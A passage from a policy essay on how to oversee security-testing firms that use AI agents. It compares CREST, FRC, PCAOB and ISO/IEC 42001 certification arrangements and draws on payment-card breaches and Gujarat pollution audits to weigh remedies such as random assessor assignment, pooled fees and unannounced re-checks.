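Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that criminals had broken into its systems and stolen card data, one of the largest thefts of its kind. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant firms and put it back a couple of months later. Heartland's chief executive blamed the assessors for giving false comfort. Visa said that no breached firm had ever been found compliant at the time of the breach.

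Visa may have been right, since a firm can pass an assessment in April and switch off a safeguard in May. But an investigator who searches a breached network will nearly always find some rule the firm had broken. If the card companies then treat the firm as non-compliant, no breach can count against the assessment. In 2018, almost a decade later, two of Heartland's insurers sued the assessor, Trustwave, to recover $30 million.

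The retailer Target also passed an assessment, in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking data on 40 million cards. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave but soon dropped the case. Both stories suggest that an assessor may have to explain little after a breach, but we can't tell from them how often assessors were lenient, because nobody hears about the certified firms that criminals left alone.

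CREST could fall into the same habit. If an accredited firm's agent shut down a hospital's network, CREST could find that the firm had ignored Annex B, expel it and never ask why its own assessment had missed the problem. Having somebody outside CREST examine both the firm and the assessment would prevent this, though it would produce an awkward report every few years.

### Who pays CREST and the FRC

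CREST is a not-for-profit organisation funded mainly by fees from the firms it accredits and from people who sit its exams. The FRC is a public body, but it is funded mostly by levies on companies that publish accounts and on the accountancy profession. Both take money from those they oversee. This could give a firm power over its inspector, depending on who chooses the inspector and whether the firm can switch to another.

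| Firm under inspection | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Can the firm switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat plant, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes, to another auditor |
| Gujarat plant, new system | A lottery | A central pool | No |
| US auditor under peer review | Usually the audit firm | The audit firm | Yes, to another reviewer |
| US auditor under the PCAOB | The PCAOB | Public companies, through a fee | No |
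| Card-payment processor | The processor, from an approved list | The processor | Yes, to another assessor |
| Holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm | The firm | Yes, to another certifier |
| CREST member | CREST | Members, through fees | Only by leaving CREST |
| UK auditor under the FRC | The FRC | Companies and the accountancy profession, through levies | No |

A CREST member can't shop for a lenient assessor, because CREST's own staff review its documents. CREST can also afford to expel a member. If its roughly 500 members all paid the same, losing one would cost it 0.2% of its membership fees. The conflict of interest is more serious when CREST writes a rule. If requiring unannounced inspections of work with agents drove away 100 members, CREST would lose 20% of those fees. That prospect could influence the drafting even if nobody acted improperly.

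The FRC faces less of this pressure because an audit firm that dislikes its rules can't take statutory audits to another regulator. But funders can still put pressure on an oversight body by withdrawing their money. Lennox and Pittman recall that the American accountants' institute withdrew funding from the board that oversaw peer review after a dispute about the board's authority. A levy fixed by law for several years would be harder to withdraw than voluntary funding.

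Certificates for AI management systems have the weakest arrangement. A security firm chooses and pays its ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, and the main safeguard is that a body such as UKAS checks the certifier. Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, and they still reported false passes. UKAS may supervise certifiers much better than the regulator supervised auditors, but nobody appears to have repeated the audits behind a random sample of these AI certificates to find out.

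Audit firms approve their own AI tools under the FRC's guidance, so the person who approves a tool may work for the firm that spent millions building it.

### Remedies and what they cost

Assigning assessors at random suits markets where firms now choose their own, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Random assignment costs little to run, but a new assessor has to learn how the firm works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where that learning takes time. Three years would probably be reasonable for a security firm that builds its own agents.

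Pooling fees stops an assessor's income from depending on the client's satisfaction. Members of a scheme would pay into a fund, which would pay every assessor at the same rate whatever the result. The rate has to cover the cost of a thorough assessment, or assessors will skimp as they did in Gujarat.

Re-checks show whether assessors are careful. Suppose an assessor takes four days, at £1,000 a day, to read a firm's agent logs and review notes. Assessing 500 firms would cost £2 million, and having a second assessor repeat one in five assessments would add £400,000, or £800 per firm. That is much less than the £40,000 that the careless firm in the earlier example saved by skipping review, although a four-person consultancy would notice it. In Gujarat, the whole reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the benefits were tentatively estimated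 at $7,300.

The timing of re-checks has to be unpredictable. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that audit firms' inspections of their own teams are often predictable, so teams work harder on the audits they expect to be inspected. After a good rating they return to their old level of effort, while a bad rating makes them work harder on that client in future. A security firm that knew CREST would look at its March jobs could supervise its agents closely only in March. A firm that has just passed also needs to remain eligible for selection.

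Publishing results lets buyers act on what inspectors find. The comparison between peer review and the PCAOB suggests publishing an overall grade and any weaknesses in the firm's quality control, including those it has since fixed. But firms will fight harder over each finding if results are published. Firms that choose their own assessors will also have more reason to replace a strict one, so publication works better when assessors are assigned at random.

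A lay majority means that most members of the board that writes the rules and decides on discipline come from outside the profession. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's board has one, whereas CREST's member companies elect its Council. Lay members would matter most when a rule affects testers' income, such as a limit on how many agents one tester may supervise. None of the studies in this section tested lay majorities, and lay members who know little about agents may accept what the testers tell them without question.

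CREST would therefore gain more from re-checks, published results and more outsiders on its Council than from random assignment. For ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the obvious thing to change is how the certifier is chosen.

### Whether outsiders know enough about agents

The best argument for leaving inspection to practitioners is that outsiders may not understand the work. When the PCAOB replaced peer reviewers with its own staff, the accounting scholar Zoe-Vonna Palmrose complained that it had "traded-off expertise for perceived independence". The PCAOB's inspectors did have experience, averaging 12 years in public practice, but auditing changes slowly compared with AI agents. Someone who left a testing firm in early 2025 has never supervised a tool like those testers use now, and might approve a dangerous set-up or object to a harmless one.

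A pollution measurement is also easier to check than a judgment about supervision. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, while two good testers could disagree about whether one person can safely watch three agents. If a second assessor disagreed with the first, CREST wouldn't necessarily know which of them was wrong. Practice networks with planted flaws partly avoid this problem, because whoever built the network knows what the flaws are.

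The Gujarat results also weaken the objection. Several audit firms worked in both systems, with the same skills, and reported more honestly in the new one. The new system changed who chose, paid and checked them without relying on less expert auditors. CREST could likewise keep using experienced testers as assessors, but draw lots to decide whom they assess and exclude their direct competitors.

CREST would still have to keep its assessors' knowledge current. Testers on loan from member firms for a year would know the latest agents, just as engineers on loan in the nuclear industry know control rooms. But they would then return to firms that their successors will inspect, and some may hope for a job at a firm they're assessing. The Gujarat experiment largely avoided this problem because the colleges that repeated the readings could never work as auditors for the plants involved. CREST would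 struggle to find people who understand agents this well and have no prospect of working for a testing firm, so it would need to re-check the borrowed assessors' work too.
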